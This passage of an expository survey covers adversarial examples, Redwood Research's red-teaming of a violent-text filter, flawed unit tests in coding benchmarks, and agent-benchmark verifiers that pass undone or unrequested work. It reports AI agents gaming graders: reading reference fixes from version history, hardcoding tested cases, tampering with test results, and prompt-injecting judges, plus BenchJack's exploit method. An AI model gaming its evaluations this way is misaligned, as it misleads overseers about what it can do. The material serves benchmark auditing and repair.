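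The theorem applies only to classifiers that make some errors. A simpler network in the same study, given unlimited training data, learned to separate the spheres perfectly and had no adversarial examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) also constructs a nearly perfect robust classifier for the two spheres. The theorem also depends on the shape of the data. *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness* (2018) extends the bound to other distributions, and *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018), by Shafahi and colleagues, addresses the question more generally. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) uses a related inequality to show that convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, have adversarial examples even when their parameters are random.

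Real images need not satisfy any of these assumptions. Gilmer and colleagues checked this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by constructing a hypothetical error set containing 1% of the images. A typical image was 6.59 away from this set. A network they trained misclassified 0.7% of the images, but a typical image was only 1.3 away from an error. The geometry of the digits would therefore allow a classifier with a similar error rate and far more distant errors, but training didn't produce one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that the sphere result probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself, since real data may lie on a more structured surface.

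Salvatore and colleagues studied trained networks instead. They adjusted random noise until a network classified it with at least 90% confidence as, for example, a cat, then measured how many independent directions the resulting images varied in. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 colour values. For an ordinary network, the resulting images in a class varied in about 3,060 directions, while real photographs of a class varied in roughly 10 to 20. So the network's cat class includes an enormous range of images that no person would call a cat, and any photograph of a dog is likely to be close to one of them.

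Across 18 networks, the set of images a network accepted tended to have lower dimension when its robust accuracy was higher. This correlation doesn't establish that lowering the dimension would fix the problem. Even for the most robust networks, the accepted set had far more dimensions than the set of real photographs. Adversarial training uses small changes to real images, and the noise images are far from any real image.

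### Redwood Research's filter for violent text

Adversarial training on images needs no new human labels, because it assumes that a slightly altered image of a horse still shows a horse. The same assumption doesn't hold for text, because changing one word can turn a harmless sentence into a violent one. When the AI safety organisation Redwood Research tried adversarial training on text, it had to pay people both to attack the classifier and to label what they wrote.

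In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), a language model continued short passages of fan fiction by one sentence, and a classifier had to block every continuation in which a character was injured. The researchers chose this task as a stand-in for settings in which a single failure would be catastrophic, so they cared about the worst case. They use "false negative" for a case where the filter accepts text it should reject, which is a false positive in the terms used so far. Clearer terms are "miss" for this error and "false alarm" for harmless text that the filter blocks.

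They first trained a classifier on 166,210 labelled passages, about 10% of them injurious. Three rounds of attack followed, and after each one they retrained the classifier on everything collected so far:

- Contractors wrote passages in a web page that displayed the classifier's score. They could submit one if they thought it described an injury and the classifier put the probability of injury below 5%. This added 1,492 training examples.
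- GPT-3 paraphrased those passages, and the team kept the versions that the classifier still missed. After labelling, this added 12,514 examples.
- Contractors got a tool that highlighted the words with most influence on the score and listed replacements for any word, ordered by how far each would lower the score. This added 4,904 examples.

To keep the comparison fair, the researchers removed one ordinary passage for every adversarial one they added. They then measured how long contractors needed, on average, to find a new miss, with these results (95% confidence intervals in brackets):

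| Attack | First classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16 to 24) | 44 minutes (31 to 67) |
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12 to 14) | 26 minutes (24 to 29) |

Training on almost 19,000 adversarial examples doubled the time an attacker needed, and the tool cancelled most of that gain. Companies that pay outsiders to attack the safety filters on their deployed language models have had broadly similar results. Attacks take much more work, but some testers still succeed.

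The misses changed somewhat with retraining. Of those the team examined, the worst by the first classifier was a remark about a character who had lost a hand, while the worst by the last was a scene in the afterlife that only implied someone's father had died. Retraining seems not to have introduced many new faults, since passages that fooled the last classifier fooled the earlier ones nearly as often.

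On ordinary text the retraining made no measurable difference. The team collected 100,033 new passages, of which 2,447 were injurious. The first and last classifiers each missed two of these. That is a rate of 0.08%, but a true rate as high as about 0.26% could produce so few misses by chance. To show that retraining had halved the rate, the team would have needed tens of thousands of injurious passages, picked out of perhaps a million or more. The low rates also depend heavily on an extremely strict threshold. The filter blocked anything with an estimated probability of injury above roughly 0.2%, and so blocked about a quarter of harmless passages. Human raters found the surviving continuations about as good as unfiltered ones, so the strictness was acceptable here, but it might not be for a grader that has to pass correct work.

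*Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (dmz, 2022), posted four months after the paper by its first author, Daniel Ziegler, gave a much less favourable account. The project originally aimed for a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never let an injury through, and it fell well short. Ziegler regretted the positive tone of the first announcement. After publication, a colleague using the tool took about 40 minutes to write a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The final classifier put the probability of injury at 0.10%, low enough to let the passage through.

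The reassessment also casts doubt on the doubled times. Ziegler suspected that much of the apparent gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the contractors' attacks, without getting better at spotting injuries in general. Many contractors had used one simple trick repeatedly, and the team had updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted attacks. The contractors also had an incentive to write borderline cases, which got the lowest scores, so the classifier saw few examples of blatant violence that it had missed. It was also a small model that hadn't learned well even from the examples it was given. At an ordinary threshold of 50%, it classified more than 99% of the held-out tool-assisted passages as harmless, although most of them were injurious.

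Quintin Pope, a commenter, reported that GPT-3 identified the exploding eyes as an injury when he asked it to go through the passage step by step. A team member replied that this was unsurprising, because the passage had been written to fool a different model. A fair comparison would give an attacker the same tool and the same amount of time to fool GPT-3.

The team made so many avoidable mistakes that Ziegler didn't regard the project as evidence that adversarial training can't work. The project does suggest that robustness won't come easily to a team that makes such mistakes. As a remedy, Ziegler proposed attacking in many small batches and retraining after each, so that a trick stops working soon after someone discovers it. That is hard when several people must read every example, and the team moved on to simpler tasks in which a program could check the answers.

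## Unit tests as graders of code: from HumanEval to SWE-bench Pro

Code is the most familiar kind of work that a program can check. Programmers call checks like those in the sorting grader "unit tests". Anyone who suspects that the tests are too weak can write more, so these graders have a long record of audit and repair.

HumanEval, from 2021, consists of 164 short Python exercises. SWE-bench, from 2023, is closer to a programmer's daily work. Its tasks come from issues (bug reports and requests for changes) in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the text of an issue and the project's code as it was before the developers dealt with the issue, and has to change the code. Programmers call this change a patch, but here "patch" means a change to the grader, so "fix" is clearer. The "reference fix" is the change the project's developers made.

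Two sets of hidden tests then grade the model's fix, as OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains:

- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass with the reference fix. They check that the issue is gone.
- Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the reference fix. They check that nothing else broke.

The model's fix must pass every test in both sets. The fail-to-pass tests come from the same contribution as the reference fix. The developers wrote them to confirm their own solution and had no reason to consider other solutions, right or wrong. The tests can therefore check too little, or require details that only the reference fix has.

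### Why some wrong program always passes

One HumanEval exercise is to write a function that returns the sorted, unique elements common to two lists. ChatGPT's solution is correct until its last line, where it converts the sorted list to a Python set, which has no guaranteed order. The expected results in HumanEval's tests, such as [2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], happen to come out of a set in ascending order, so the function passes. When both input lists are [6, 8, 1], it returns [8, 1, 6] instead of [1, 6, 8].

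A test with that input catches this function, but no finite number of tests can catch every wrong one. Consider:

```
def common(l1, l2):
    if 1000 in l1:
        return []
    return sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))
```

This function is wrong whenever the first list contains 1000 and the lists share an element, but it passes if 1000 appears nowhere in the tests. Replacing 1000 with any other number that the tests don't contain gives another wrong function that passes. Finitely many tests contain finitely many numbers, so there are infinitely many such functions, and adding a test with 1000 in it removes one of them.

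Few people would write this function by accident. A benchmark's accuracy depends on how many of the wrong programs that models actually submit pass its tests.

### EvalPlus: eighty times as many tests

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, measured this for HumanEval. Their system, EvalPlus, raised the average number of tests per exercise from 9.6 to 764.1. It works as follows:

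1. ChatGPT reads the reference solution and some existing test inputs, and writes new inputs meant to reach difficult cases.
2. A program picks one of these inputs at random and alters it according to its type. It may add 1 to a number, repeat an item in a list or cut a piece out of a text.
3. The program discards any input that the exercise doesn't allow, and returns the others to the pool for further alteration.
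4. The grader runs the submitted function and the reference solution on all the inputs, and fails the function if any output differs.

Liu and colleagues regraded 26 models. The largest drop in pass rate ranged from 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on how many attempts a model had at each exercise. Two open models moved ahead of ChatGPT, which they had not beaten on the original tests.

Most of the new tests were unnecessary. The researchers selected a subset that ran the same branches of code, caught the same planted bugs and rejected the same wrong programs from other models. The subset averaged 16.1 tests per exercise and was almost as effective as the full set.

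Step 4 treats the reference solution as the intended standard, but Liu and colleagues found that some of HumanEval's reference solutions were wrong. Somebody can at least check the reference solution to a short exercise against a fairly exact description, whereas GitHub issues are seldom that exact.

### Tests that demand what the task never stated

In one SWE-bench task, a user of the scikit-learn library reports that a function ignores its "copy" setting and asks whether he is missing something. The developers decided to phase the setting out, so the hidden test requires a warning with the exact wording they chose in a discussion the model can't see. A model could handle the issue sensibly and still have almost no chance of passing.

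OpenAI worked with 93 Python developers to screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks for such problems. Three developers labelled each task, and OpenAI used the most severe label. This process flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might reject valid fixes and 38.3% for vague descriptions. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks for these or other serious problems, and chose 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score was 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one. The new set has a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the screening had removed impossible tasks.

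The screening form for SWE-bench Verified had a specific question about tests that reject valid fixes, but developers could report tests that accept wrong fixes only in a free-text box for other major problems. The screening was therefore not a strong check on false positives, and it also missed many false negatives.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, published in February. The company reviewed the 138 Verified tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of these tasks.

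- In 35.5%, the tests enforced a detail of the reference fix. For example, the tests for one task in the pylint project import a function called get_annotation. The description doesn't mention this name, so a correct fix that uses another name fails before any test has run.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour outside the description. One change to the mathematics library SymPy had resolved three issues, and the task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three.
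- The remaining 5.1% had various other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 often failed, where impossible tests are more likely to be found. It amounts to 82 tasks, so at least 16.4% of all 500 are flawed. Epoch AI, a research institute, had estimated that only 5% to 10% of Verified was flawed, citing the three-person screening as one of its main reasons. That estimate looks too low given the later audit.

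Over-specific tests also reward models for having seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a parameter called edit_only that the description didn't specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from Django's release notes. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

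### Coverage and mutation

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, March 2026) looked for the opposite error in Verified, tests that check too little. One Django task changes how the software hands a database password to another program. The function that does this accepts only text, so the reference fix first converts the password to text. The original test used a text password, so 25 fixes by AI agents passed without the conversion. They would fail if the password were stored as a number.

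The system, also called SWE-ABS, strengthens tests in two stages. The first uses coverage, a measure of which lines of code the tests run.

1. A language model reads the issue, the reference fix and the existing tests, and writes additional tests.
2. The model looks through these tests for details that only the reference fix would satisfy, such as an exact error message, and rewrites them. The system keeps the tests that the reference fix passes.
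3. A program traces which lines in the same function or class affect the changed lines or depend on them.
4. A coverage tool lists the traced lines that no test runs, and the model writes tests to reach them.

Coverage can't show whether a test would notice a mistake. A single test runs every line of ChatGPT's function for common elements and still passes it. Mutation deals with this by starting from a wrong program and checking whether the tests reject it. In the traditional form, a tool makes one small change to correct code, such as replacing "<" with "≤". (EvalPlus alters the inputs, whereas mutation testing alters the program.) The second stage of SWE-ABS has a language model write whole fixes that look plausible and are wrong:

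1. The model alters the reference fix so that it contains a subtle fault but still passes the original tests.
2. Three language models vote on whether the altered fix is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves the same as the reference.
3. The system runs the tests from the first stage on the altered fixes and records the false positives and false negatives.
4. The model writes a new test to catch each false positive and loosens the tests responsible for each false negative.

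Yu and colleagues then regraded 11,041 fixes by the 30 leading agents, all of which had passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.78%), including at least one fix in 251 of the 500 tasks (50.2%). The first-place agent fell to fifth as its score dropped from 78.80% to 62.20%.

The tests from the first step exposed a faulty fix in 190 tasks. The coverage step, which targeted unexecuted lines, raised this to 198, and the mutation step raised it to 251. A capable model could therefore easily find much of the weakness by writing more tests. The researchers read 100 of the rejected fixes and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete solutions that handled the main case but missed others.

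### New tests with errors of their own

SWE-ABS has two steps designed to keep tests from copying the reference fix. Even so, Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks by hand and found 53 in which the added tests were tied to details of the reference and would have rejected correct fixes. They corrected those tests before calculating the final results. The main finding doesn't depend on the corrections, since the new tests reject 1,683 fixes, about 15%, with those 53 tasks excluded.

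Correct fixes often look different from the reference. In *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) cite a study in which 45 of 177 fixes that people had judged correct differed from the developers' own code, some by changing a different part of the program. Different behaviour is better evidence of an error than different code, but it isn't conclusive if the issue doesn't specify the behaviour.

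*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how often language models get such tests wrong. Rajan had a model write tests to block known exploits of Verified tasks, then ran each test on the reference fix. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) rejected the reference fix. Some had simple bugs, such as a wrong import path, and one asserted the opposite of the function's documented behavior. In a run that did not check the tests against the reference fix, a language-model judge reported that new tests had repaired seven of eight exploitable tasks. When Rajan ran those tests on the exploits, he could confirm only one repair.

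### SWE-bench Pro before and after repair

SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks from 11 projects in several programming languages. People added written requirements to each issue so that models would have less to guess. The best models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Then, in July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

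An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated them by running tests and examining failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decisions. This review found 200 broken tasks, 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks and found 249 broken, 34.1% of the benchmark. The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little, which were the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks according to the engineers and 4.1% according to the ag
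ents' review. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro.

Yu and colleagues tried SWE-ABS on 150 SWE-bench Pro tasks, drawn from those that at least one agent had passed. Agents' scores fell by an average of 16.46 percentage points, compared with 14.56 on SWE-bench Verified. Pro's tasks were much harder for the agents than Verified's, but its tests were no better at rejecting wrong fixes.

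Dan, Da and colleagues released a repaired version of SWE-bench Pro in October 2026 (*SWE-Bench Pro V2*). They reviewed all 731 tasks, repaired 391 and dropped 89, which left 642. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the problems that automated audits had flagged. About half of the 480 changed or dropped tasks had faults in the grading scripts or the software environment, such as a crash that counted as a failed test. In another 141, the tests required something the instructions didn't mention.

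In those 141 cases, the team usually added the missing requirement to the instructions and left the tests alone. This removes the false negative by changing the intended standard to match the grader. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix, then wrote a fix from the new instructions, and the team accepted the repair only if that fix passed the hidden tests.

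That procedure is good at catching over-specific tests but can't catch weak ones. Where the tests left part of a change unchecked, the engineers dropped 33 tasks and added one assertion to another, but wrote no new tests. The repair closed several ways of tampering with the grading. Otherwise, it made the benchmark fairer to correct fixes and did much less to keep wrong ones from passing.

Rajan attacked 100 of the 642 repaired tasks with Claude Sonnet 5.5. The model made one attempt with only what an ordinary agent sees and another with access to the tests as well. Rajan counted a passing fix as an exploit only if it failed an additional test that the reference fix passed, and found exploits for 23 of the 100 tasks. One exploit used a table of the 16 queries in the tests instead of a program that rewrites database queries. Another added a security option that blocked only the two arguments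 used in the tests. For another 35 tasks, the checks didn't settle whether the passing fixes were correct, so the true rate for this attacker could be anywhere from 23% to 58%.

Knowing that a task accepts an exploit isn't enough to estimate how often ordinary submissions use one. On DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, the same attack succeeded on 9 of 112 tasks. But when Rajan examined 1,344 passing fixes by five leading models on that benchmark, he confirmed only 12 as wrong. Language models made all of these judgements, and he counted a fix as wrong only after several models agreed, so 12 is a lower bound.

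### SWE-Gym: errors in training data

Developers also use tests of this kind as rewards when training coding agents. SWE-Gym is a collection of 2,438 training tasks built in much the same way as SWE-bench. Its makers checked that the reference fix passes and the original code fails, but those checks cannot detect tests that pass an incorrect fix or fail a different correct one. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) audits both kinds of error.

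To find tests that reject correct fixes, two language models reviewed each assertion (a single condition that a test checks) in the fail-to-pass tests. If either model flagged an assertion as suspect, both wrote a fix that followed the issue but differed from the reference fix on that point. The researchers recorded an error only if the tests rejected such a fix and the model that wrote it still judged it a reasonable reading of the issue. Of 2,001 tasks, 1,091 (55%) had at least one such error, and the two models agreed on 963 of them.

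A passing fix counted as wrong only if both models labeled it incorrect and a script showed that it broke something that worked in the original code. Of 1,854 different passing fixes, 26.1% met this standard. The true share could be higher, because the standard excludes fixes that are only incomplete and the models left another 37.3% undecided. It could also be lower, because when two of the researchers checked 15 of the fixes counted as wrong, one agreed with the label on only 10 and the other on only 12.

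Adding a missing requirement sometimes made a large difference. In one task, one extra sentence raised a small model's successes from zero to seven out of eight attempts. But only 184 of 588 attempted repairs passed another audit.

Zhang and colleagues also compared training the small model on 512 original tasks with training it on 512 audited tasks of similar difficulty. The model trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 points higher on part of Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro V2. They then turned the scripts that had exposed wrong fixes into 493 new tests, which caught about a quarter of the false positives. Training with those tests did not detectably change the model's scores on new tasks.

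### Why the figures don't form a trend

| Date | Audit | What it examined | Result | Error it looked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Liu and colleagues | 164 HumanEval exercises, 26 models | Pass rates down by up to 19.3% to 28.9% | Wrong programs pass |
| August 2024 | OpenAI | 1,699 SWE-bench tasks | 61.1% with possibly unfair tests | Correct fixes fail |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | 138 of 500 Verified tasks | At least 59.4% flawed | Mainly correct fixes fail |
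| March 2026 | Yu and colleagues | 500 Verified tasks | 50.2% strengthened | Wrong fixes pass |
| March 2026 | Yu and colleagues | 11,041 passing fixes on Verified | 19.78% rejected | Wrong fixes pass |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | 731 SWE-bench Pro tasks | About 30% broken | Both |
| October 2026 | Dan and colleagues | 731 SWE-bench Pro tasks | 480 repaired or dropped | Both, and faulty grading set-ups |
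| November 2026 | Rajan | 100 of 642 SWE-bench Pro V2 tasks | 23 accept an exploit | Wrong fixes pass |
| November 2026 | Zhang and colleagues | 2,001 SWE-Gym tasks | 55% flawed | Correct fixes fail |
| November 2026 | Zhang and colleagues | 1,854 passing fixes on SWE-Gym tasks | 26.1% wrong | Wrong fixes pass |

The fall from 59.4% to 30% to 23% doesn't show that the tests are steadily improving. The 59.4% is a share of tasks that a strong model often failed, and a model may fail a task because its tests reject correct fixes. In a sample of SWE-Gym tasks, Zhang and colleagues found such tests in 74% of the tasks that their small model never solved and in 20% of those it sometimes solved. The 23% counts only tasks whose tests accept wrong fixes, not those whose tests reject correct ones.

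The results depend on the attacker at least as much as on the sample. UTBoost, an earlier system for adding tests to SWE-bench, exposed faulty fixes in 10 of the 500 Verified tasks, while SWE-ABS exposed them in 251, using the same 11,041 submissions. Rajan attacked 49 Verified tasks with two models, using the same tests for both. Claude Sonnet 4 found a passing fix that behaved differently from the reference in 22.4% of the tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 57.8%, averaged over three runs. Sonnet 5.5's rate fell to 32.0% without the part of the reference fix that Rajan had been showing it.

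Even these rates depend on what counts as an error, because a fix that behaves differently from the reference may still be valid. When Rajan counted only differences on inputs that the issue describes, the rates were 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5. An earlier version of his audit reported 28.6% for Sonnet 4 because it counted three tasks in which the attacker's only passing "exploits" were the correct fix.

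Wu and colleagues reviewed 33 studies of tests and program repair and declined to calculate an overall rate of wrong fixes, because the studies used different submissions and different rules for deciding what was correct. For the same reasons, the audits in the table don't support a trend line. None of them attacked a set of tests, repaired it, and attacked it again with the same attacker, budget and definition of an error, as would be needed to find out whether test repair is converging.

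## Agent benchmarks: verifiers that pass work not done or changes not requested

A coding benchmark grades a program, while an agent benchmark grades a whole run, in which the agent may have sent payments, edited records or moved files on a simulated computer. The benchmark puts this environment into a known starting state and gives the agent a task. The agent acts through its tools until it stops, and a verifier then examines some of the evidence:

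- the agent's final answer or its messages to a user
- the record of its actions, such as the requests it sent to an app
- the final state of the environment, such as the files or database records that now exist.

The final state is usually the best evidence of the three. An agent can write that it has cancelled a booking when it hasn't, and only the database shows whether it did. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai et al., 2026), a system that writes verifiers automatically, therefore gives the final state precedence over the agent's messages wherever both bear on a requirement.

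But some tasks require no change to the state. The same team audited 146 tasks in τ²-bench, a later version of the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. In 24 of them the reference solution doesn't change the database, and for 23 of those the verifier checks only the database, so an agent that does nothing gets full marks. On another 33 tasks the verifier rejected an agent that did nothing but accepted at least one run that was nearly right, such as one that skipped a required step. It caught only about half of such runs on those 33 tasks.

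A verifier that reads the state also depends on the simulated tools that write it. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, compared 34 such tools with their own documentation. The clearest mismatch was in MedAgentBench, where agents work with simulated patient records. Its designers chose not to carry out any changes to the records, and said so in their paper. But the agent gets a message that its request was "executed successfully", and the verifier accepts this message as evidence. A passing run therefore shows only that the agent sent a suitable request.

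In τ²-bench, a tool that adds mobile data to a phone line should refuse if the line is suspended, but that check had been disabled in the code. Bellibatlu and colleagues built 1,120 runs that add data to a suspended line. The verifier rewarded all of them, and failed the same runs when the tool correctly refused. None of the benchmark's reference solutions adds data to a suspended line, so the fault may have had little effect on published scores.

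The tools an agent needs for its task may also give it access to the grader. SWE-bench runs its tests in the same container (an isolated software environment) as the submitted fix and reads the results from there. A fix can therefore include code that changes the reported results.

### High scores without solving a task

In April 2026 a team at the University of California, Berkeley, reported on an automated agent that looked for ways to cheat on eight agent benchmarks. Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that the agent solved none of the tasks but scored 100% on five of the benchmarks, roughly 100% on a sixth, about 98% on GAIA, which tests general-purpose assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, which consists of tasks on a desktop computer.

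The team's paper, by Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, describes a scanner called BenchJack and its results on ten benchmarks. BenchJack directs a coding agent through three stages:

1. The agent reads the benchmark's code and maps how grading works, including which code assigns the score and where the output of the model under test enters it.
2. It goes through a list of eight known classes of flaw, with help from ordinary code-scanning tools, and records each flaw it finds with its location, its severity and the tasks it affects.
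3. It writes an exploit, runs it through the benchmark's official entry point, and revises it to pass as many tasks as possible without solving them.

The exploit may use only information a model could see and actions it could take during the evaluation. BenchJack has read all the grading code beforehand, so it is a verifier-aware attacker. A model in an ordinary run would have to discover the exploit for itself.

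Wang and colleagues drew up the eight classes from earlier incidents:

| Class of flaw | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the grader share an environment, so the agent can interfere with grading |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can find the reference answers |
| Remote code execution | The grader runs code that the agent supplied |
| Prompt injection | The agent's answer contains instructions that sway a language-model judge |
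| Weak string matching | An answer passes because it contains the expected characters somewhere |
| Gaps in the grading logic | The grader checks an easier property than the one intended, or skips a check |
| Trusting untrusted output | The grader relies on results that the agent could have altered |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers the task doesn't need, which make other flaws easier to exploit |

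BenchJack reported 219 flaws and produced a working exploit for all ten benchmarks. The exploits achieved near-perfect scores on nine of them, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench (tasks on a command line) and WebArena (tasks on websites). Only AgentBench, a mixed collection of tasks, stayed below 90%. The exploit score on OSWorld was above 90%, up from 73% in the April audit.

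Most of the flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. Single-task flaws barely changed the overall score, however many there were, while one flaw in the shared grading system could let an agent pass every task. The benchmark-wide flaws were usually isolation failures or misplaced trust in output, because exploiting either requires no knowledge of the individual tasks.

These results show what the benchmarks permit, which may be very different from what models do. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), Luo, Luu and colleagues at the data company Scale AI looked for exploits in 3,810 passing runs by real models. Language-model judges read each run and recorded a violation only if they found evidence of an exploit, of the agent's intent to use it, and of its relevance to the grade. As a check, two of the researchers labelled 39 runs. They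 agreed with each other on 31, and the judges gave the same label on all 31.

On SWE-bench Pro, the judges found violations on 24% of the tasks compared for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 73% for its later model Fable 5. The rate fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's models, it fell from 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol to zero for GPT-6 Astra. In many of the violations, the model found the reference solution in the project's version history. On Terminal-Bench, where BenchJack's exploit passed nearly every task, the rate was 1.3% for GPT-5.5 and 12.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The models didn't all have the same access to version history and the internet, so changes in the models may not fully explain the falling rates.

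### Three rounds of repair

Wang and colleagues had a second coding agent patch each benchmark against the exploit BenchJack had found, then used BenchJack to attack the patched version. The audits of coding tests never repeated the same attack after a repair.

Nearly all the patches cut the original exploit's success rate to almost zero. But BenchJack then found new exploits, and only four patches had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable. Wang and colleagues blame the basic design of such benchmarks. For example, a small code change can't separate an agent and a grader that run in the same process.

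They continued with AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro, the four benchmarks on which the first patch had held up best. The share of exploitable tasks fell with each round. After the third round, it was zero on WebArena and OSWorld and below 10% on the other two.

This is progress, and against a fixed attacker it looks like convergence. But the researchers chose these benchmarks because the first repair had gone well, and a result of zero means only that BenchJack found no further exploits. The same coding agent, Claude Code, was both attacker and defender, so it may have missed the same flaws in both roles. A falling attack success rate also doesn't show that the patched graders still accept correct work.

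Luo and colleagues ran into the problem of overlooked routes in three repairs of their own. One patch blocked the exploit in the recorded run, but an agent could still reach the same protected information another way. So they replayed the old exploit, let fresh agents attempt the patched task, and judged every new pass by the original standard. With the final patches, no attempt reached the protected information, and the judges found every pass legitimate.

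### The requested change and nothing else

BenchJack searches for ways an agent can get credit without doing the work. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) looked for a different error, in which the verifier passes an agent that does the work but also makes changes nobody requested.

Let R be the collection of record changes that a task requests, and E the collection that a run makes, leaving out details such as timestamps and record numbers. A correct run meets two conditions:

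- The postcondition is that the requested change happened: everything in R is also in E.
- The frame condition is that nothing else changed: E contains nothing beyond R.

Together they require E = R, with repeated records counted separately. If a task has several acceptable outcomes, E must match one of them. The second condition is named after the frame problem, the difficulty of specifying everything that an action leaves unchanged, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969.

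AppWorld is a benchmark in which agents operate simulated everyday apps. One task asks the agent to send payment requests to the coworkers who haven't paid their share of a work dinner. The reference solution sends three requests. Abrich repeated the last request, so one coworker received two for the same debt, and the run still passed the tests.

The tests check which database tables changed and that the earlier requests are intact. They then match each new request to an expected share by the recipient's name. The duplicate has the same recipient as the request it copies, so the two merge into a single entry. Because no test counts the new requests, the four are treated as three.

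Abrich found this by mutating correct runs, as SWE-ABS did with code fixes. For each of 48 AppWorld tasks (three versions of each of 16 templates), he edited a run by hand, carried out the edited version through the benchmark's normal actions, and inspected the stored data separately before calling the verifier.

Repeating the last change produced 39 passes. In 33 of them, the repeat added nothing the separate check could count, so he didn't treat them as errors. The other six were confirmed false positives: the three versions of the dinner task and three of a task in which the agent adds songs to a queue, where the repeat added one song twice.

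One extra assertion per template fixed both. The dinner task's assertion requires exactly one new request for each coworker who owes money, and the song task's requires the queue to grow by exactly the requested number of songs. The repaired tests rejected all six duplicates and accepted the six correct runs. They also accepted 13 earlier agent runs that the original tests had passed. In one of those runs, the agent had also started playing music, which the task hadn't requested and a count of queued songs can't detect.

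### WorkArena's disappearing flag

WorkArena, a set of browser tasks on the business software ServiceNow, checks for unrequested changes. Its verifier checks the fields named in the task against the saved record. For the other fields on a form, it relies on a script in the web page that sets a warning flag if any of them changes. Submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases the flag.

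Abrich planned 84 pairs of runs, each with a correct run and one that also filled in an extra field. Only 36 pairs were usable. In the other 48, either the set-up failed its checks or the extra field was hidden or locked. The usable pairs cover 12 fields on two kinds of form. When Abrich called the verifier once, after submission, it passed all 36 runs with the extra field filled in, along with the correct ones.

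The software that runs WorkArena can also call the verifier after every action. In that mode the result depended on which field the agent filled last:

| Extra field | When the agent filled it | Edited runs that earned full reward |
|---|---|---|
| Any type | First | 0 of 12 |
| Drop-down list | Last | 0 of 4 |
| Text, or a link to another record | Last | 8 of 8 |

The likely cause is timing. A browser reports a change in a drop-down list immediately, but reports a change in a text field only when the user leaves the field. If the text field comes last, the user next clicks the submit button, and the page that holds the flag is gone before the verifier reads it. A modified verifier that stored the flag outside the page rejected all 12 edited runs and accepted all 12 correct ones.

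Planted omissions and wrong values produced no confirmed false positives on either benchmark. The verifiers rejected 252 of 261 such runs, and the other nine were harmless because the form already contained the requested value. This contrast is weaker than it looks because Abrich designed the edits after reading the verifiers' code, so he knew where the gaps were likely to be. He also founded a company whose software checks whether automated actions had their intended effect, though he has published his code and evidence.

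Other benchmarks also pass incorrect work. Zhang, Bai and colleagues confirmed errors in the verifiers of 27 of 82 tasks from Agents' Last Exam. One of these verifiers compares five totals from a table of transactions and gives full marks even if the agent assigns every transaction to "unknown customer".

Agents sometimes send duplicate payment requests without anyone planting them. Among 249 released AppWorld runs that created a payment request, Abrich found 29 that made the same request twice, and in six of these the database held two identical requests. All 29 runs failed, several because the tests for those tasks do count requests, so none passed undeservedly. But three published training methods use AppWorld tasks that include the dinner task, and their rewards depend only on the test results. On that task, a run that sent a duplicate would earn the same full reward as a correct run,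 so training would neither encourage nor discourage duplicates. Abrich trained no models, so the practical effect is unknown.

### How much isolation can fix

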